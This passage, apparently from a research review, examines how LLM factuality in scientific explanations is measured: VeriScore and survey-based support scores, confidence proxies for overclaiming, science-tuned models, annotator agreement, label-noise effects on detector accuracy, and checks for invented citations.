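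*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces one of the two measures of support, VeriScore, which is designed for long answers that mix facts with other material. A model extracts only verifiable claims from each sentence, using a few neighbouring sentences to replace words like "they" with names. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state and includes the details needed to identify it, so the model would skip a comparison such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a model decides whether up to ten results support it.

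The final score is F1@K, with the target K set at 19 in SciFactCheck. If a paragraph has 20 claims and the search finds support for 15, the supported share is 15/20, the recall term is 15/19, and the score is 0.77.

A low VeriScore, like a low FActScore, does not mean that a text contains many false statements. When people compared 320 claims with the search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims conflicted with the evidence.

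Explanations make this problem worse because their claims are longer, averaging 12 words in one sample compared with 7 for biographies. The claims also often link one fact to another. One model wrote that winning a 1968 karate championship had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists. A search could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one led to the other. Researchers still use the method, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) ran it with GPT-5.

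### Two scores for the same paragraph

The other measure of support is an open version of FActScore that looks for evidence only in the survey paper or encyclopedia article the concept came from. Across 15,000 paragraphs by six models, its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with VeriScore's.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the difference in sources. A survey can leave out a basic fact that many websites repeat. The web search was limited to documents from the past year, and some of its sources were poor. For arts and humanities, it used Facebook more than any other site. But the two pipelines also used different models to judge the claims and different scoring formulas, so the sources may not account for the whole gap.

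### Overclaims and confident wording

An overclaim exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding. The paper's example is "Cognitive behavioural therapy eliminates all symptoms of depression." The therapy can help, so the claim has some basis, but "eliminates all" goes far beyond the evidence.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues found no ready-made measure of overclaiming, so they used two indirect ones. A classifier rated how certain each sentence sounded on a scale from 1 to 6, and the paragraph's score was the average of these ratings. They also averaged the log probabilities that the model gave to its own words, as a measure of its internal confidence. They acknowledge that neither has been shown to measure overclaiming.

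Neither measure compares a claim with the evidence. The incorrect claim "Potassium ions flow into the cell" sounds as certain as the correct version. A firm statement is also appropriate when the evidence is strong. For SciHal, Li and colleagues had experts compare claims with abstracts and label exaggerations directly.

Confident wording had almost no correlation with either measure of support or with the validity of the citations, so a reader cannot judge a paragraph's accuracy by its tone. However, the experiment was unlikely to reveal such a correlation because the prompt required factual claims and nearly all the paragraphs sounded confident. The average confidence scores for the 18 models ranged only from 4.75 to 4.91.

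### Models tuned on scientific text

Seven of the open models are general models trained further on scientific material. The table gives their average scores, with the original models' scores in brackets. The citation score combines the share of references that are real with the number of real references, up to a target of five.

| Science-tuned model | Support in the survey | VeriScore | Citations |
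|---|---|---|---|
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.598 (0.652) | 0.549 (0.594) | 0.212 (0.250) |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.604 (0.667) | Not tested | 0.278 (0.323) |
| S1-Base-8B | 0.605 (0.671) | Not tested | 0.164 (0.274) |
| S1-Base-32B | 0.608 (0.660) | Not tested | 0.231 (0.373) |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0.628 (0.650) | 0.629 (0.604) | 0.327 (0.400) |
| SciTulu-7B | 0.632 (0.627) | Not tested | 0.013 (0.059) |
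| SciTulu-70B | 0.655 (0.656) | 0.653 (0.662) | 0.177 (0.300) |

The science-tuned models did worse overall, but the differences in support were small. Support in the survey fell clearly in five pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs. OpenScholar, which is designed to work with retrieved papers, had a higher VeriScore than its base model.

Citation scores fell in every pair, partly because models gave fewer references. The target is five, so a model that gives two references, both real, scores only 0.57. SciTulu-7B averaged 0.2 usable references per prompt and often repeated the two examples in the instructions.

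The paper also concludes that science-tuned models are less confident internally but sound more assertive. This is true of the groups as a whole, but only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, showed both changes. The three largest science-tuned models assigned higher probabilities to their own words than their base models did to theirs. The pairs also differ in training data and method, so the comparison cannot show which part of the extra training made the models worse.

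### Which sentences can be checked

Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested the automatic scores in a pilot study with 958 claims by GPT-4o mini and Sonar. The claims covered 50 concepts chosen for having the highest or lowest scores in their field. Two volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in the field labelled each claim. They decided whether it was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether a reference document supported it. The document combined the survey paper with VeriScore's search results.

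| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators: is the claim worth checking? | 77% | 0.29 |
| Two annotators: is it supported? | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and annotators: is it supported? | 69% | 0.27 |
| Survey-based score and annotators: is it supported? | 61% | 0.05 |

VeriScore's labels matched the annotators' labels almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This overstates VeriScore's accuracy, because the annotators relied mainly on the same search results that it had used. A misleading snippet could therefore lead both to the same wrong label.

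Agreement on support was highest in the life sciences (kappa = 0.57) and lowest in arts and humanities (0.06). It also varied greatly between concepts. The two annotators gave the same label to only three of the 20 claims about video diffusion models, which suggests they were applying different standards and not just making occasional mistakes.

Both annotators considered "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" worth checking. Both rejected a claim that certain image models lead to more accurate representations, because it gave no baseline for comparison. They disagreed about a claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants. They also disagreed about a claim that climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict, since one annotator took "conflict" to include any kind and the other found it too vague.

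How annotators treat vague claims can change a text's error rate considerably. Suppose a paragraph makes ten claims, of which six are specific and true, one is specific and false, and three are vague. An annotator who leaves out the vague claims finds one error in seven (14%), while one who counts them as errors for lack of support finds four in ten (40%).

Leaving out vague claims can also hide overclaims. The word "superior" in the claim about silver nanoparticles may be an exaggeration, and it also makes the claim hard to check. Only 654 of the 958 claims passed both annotators' tests, so the 72% agreement on support does not cover the most disputed sentences.

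### How disputed labels distort a detector's score

Even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose each annotator is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent. Agreement of 72% then implies that q is about 0.83, by the calculation used earlier for ReFACT. If a detector's true accuracy is a, and its mistakes are independent of the annotator's, its accuracy against one annotator's labels will be

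measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

A perfect detector would therefore score 83%. One that is right 90% of the time would score 77%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 70%. The difference between the last two shrinks from 10 percentage points to less than 7, so a tester needs more claims to tell them apart.

AUROC can drop more when errors are rare, as with the web-search labels for the entity probes. If 20% of the claims are false, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.75 against one annotator's labels.

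These calculations can also be too pessimistic or too generous. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will score higher than it should, as may have happened with VeriScore. If both annotators tend to miss the same errors, their agreement will make the labels look more accurate than they are.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that experts miss many errors. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports that AI systems had written on the specialists' own topics. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, and at least 33 of their 56 mistakes were on claims with planted errors.

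The specialists were much more accurate when they reviewed an AI agent's work. The agent searched for evidence and gave its own verdict on each claim. Where it disagreed with the existing label, the specialist decided which was better supported. In the first round, the agent alone was right about 73% of the time, and the specialists' revised labels were right 80% of the time. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. The first labelling took 65.5% of their time, so the three reviews together took about half as long.

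On the resulting benchmark, VeriScore with GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 52.5%. It correctly labelled only 37% of the supported claims, probably because the evidence for a complex claim rarely fits in a search snippet.

Huang and colleagues also re-checked some older labels. Their search-based detector agreed with 84.6% of the labels in a test on SciFact. After reviewing the disagreements, they estimated the detector's accuracy at 94.7%. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it, because claims that both the detector and the label got wrong are not reviewed. A fairer audit would also re-check a random sample of the claims on which the detector and the label agreed.

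Agreement can also be poor outside science. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, experts who checked factual claims had an agreement of 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. The most experienced experts settled the final labels, and an AI judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against them.

### Looking up invented citations

False citations are the easiest of SciFactCheck's three error types to check, because a bibliographic index usually shows whether a work exists. Checking them still requires a lookup, but only in a catalogue of titles, and nobody has to decide whether a claim is too vague.

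SciFactCheck's tool, CiteVal, searches Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. It accepts a reference if Crossref lists a title at least 90% similar to the one cited. An annotator checked 115 references from two small models by hand and found that about 70% were invented. CiteVal classified 104 of the 115 correctly, but accepted eight invented references and rejected three real ones. With the threshold at 80%, it would have accepted 24 invented ones. Only six references included a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, and none of the six was correct.

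Wrong details in a reference are harder to catch than invented titles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or journal. CiteVal ignores these details because genuine records of the same paper often differ, for example when it appears first as a preprint and a year later in a journal. So CiteVal would accept a real title with invented authors.

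Reported rates of invented references vary widely. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 636 references in which 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented. A 2026 test of 13 models, cited in the BibTeX paper, found rates between 14% and 95%.

Invented references have also reached published research. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences found at least one invented reference in 0.28% of the 2024 papers and 2.59% of the 2025 papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a scan found invented citations in 50 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, and that the reviewers had not flagged them.

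A real reference can still be misleading. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models for references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus, and looked up the titles in the Semantic Scholar index. They note that a model may attribute a false claim to a paper that exists. In the SciFactCheck pilot, 10 of the 35 references that the annotator judged to be real had nothing to do with the concept, all of them in arts and humanities. A title search cannot catch these. Even when a paper is relevant, someone has to read it to judge whether it supports the claim, and the pilot's annotators often disagreed on that kind of judgment.
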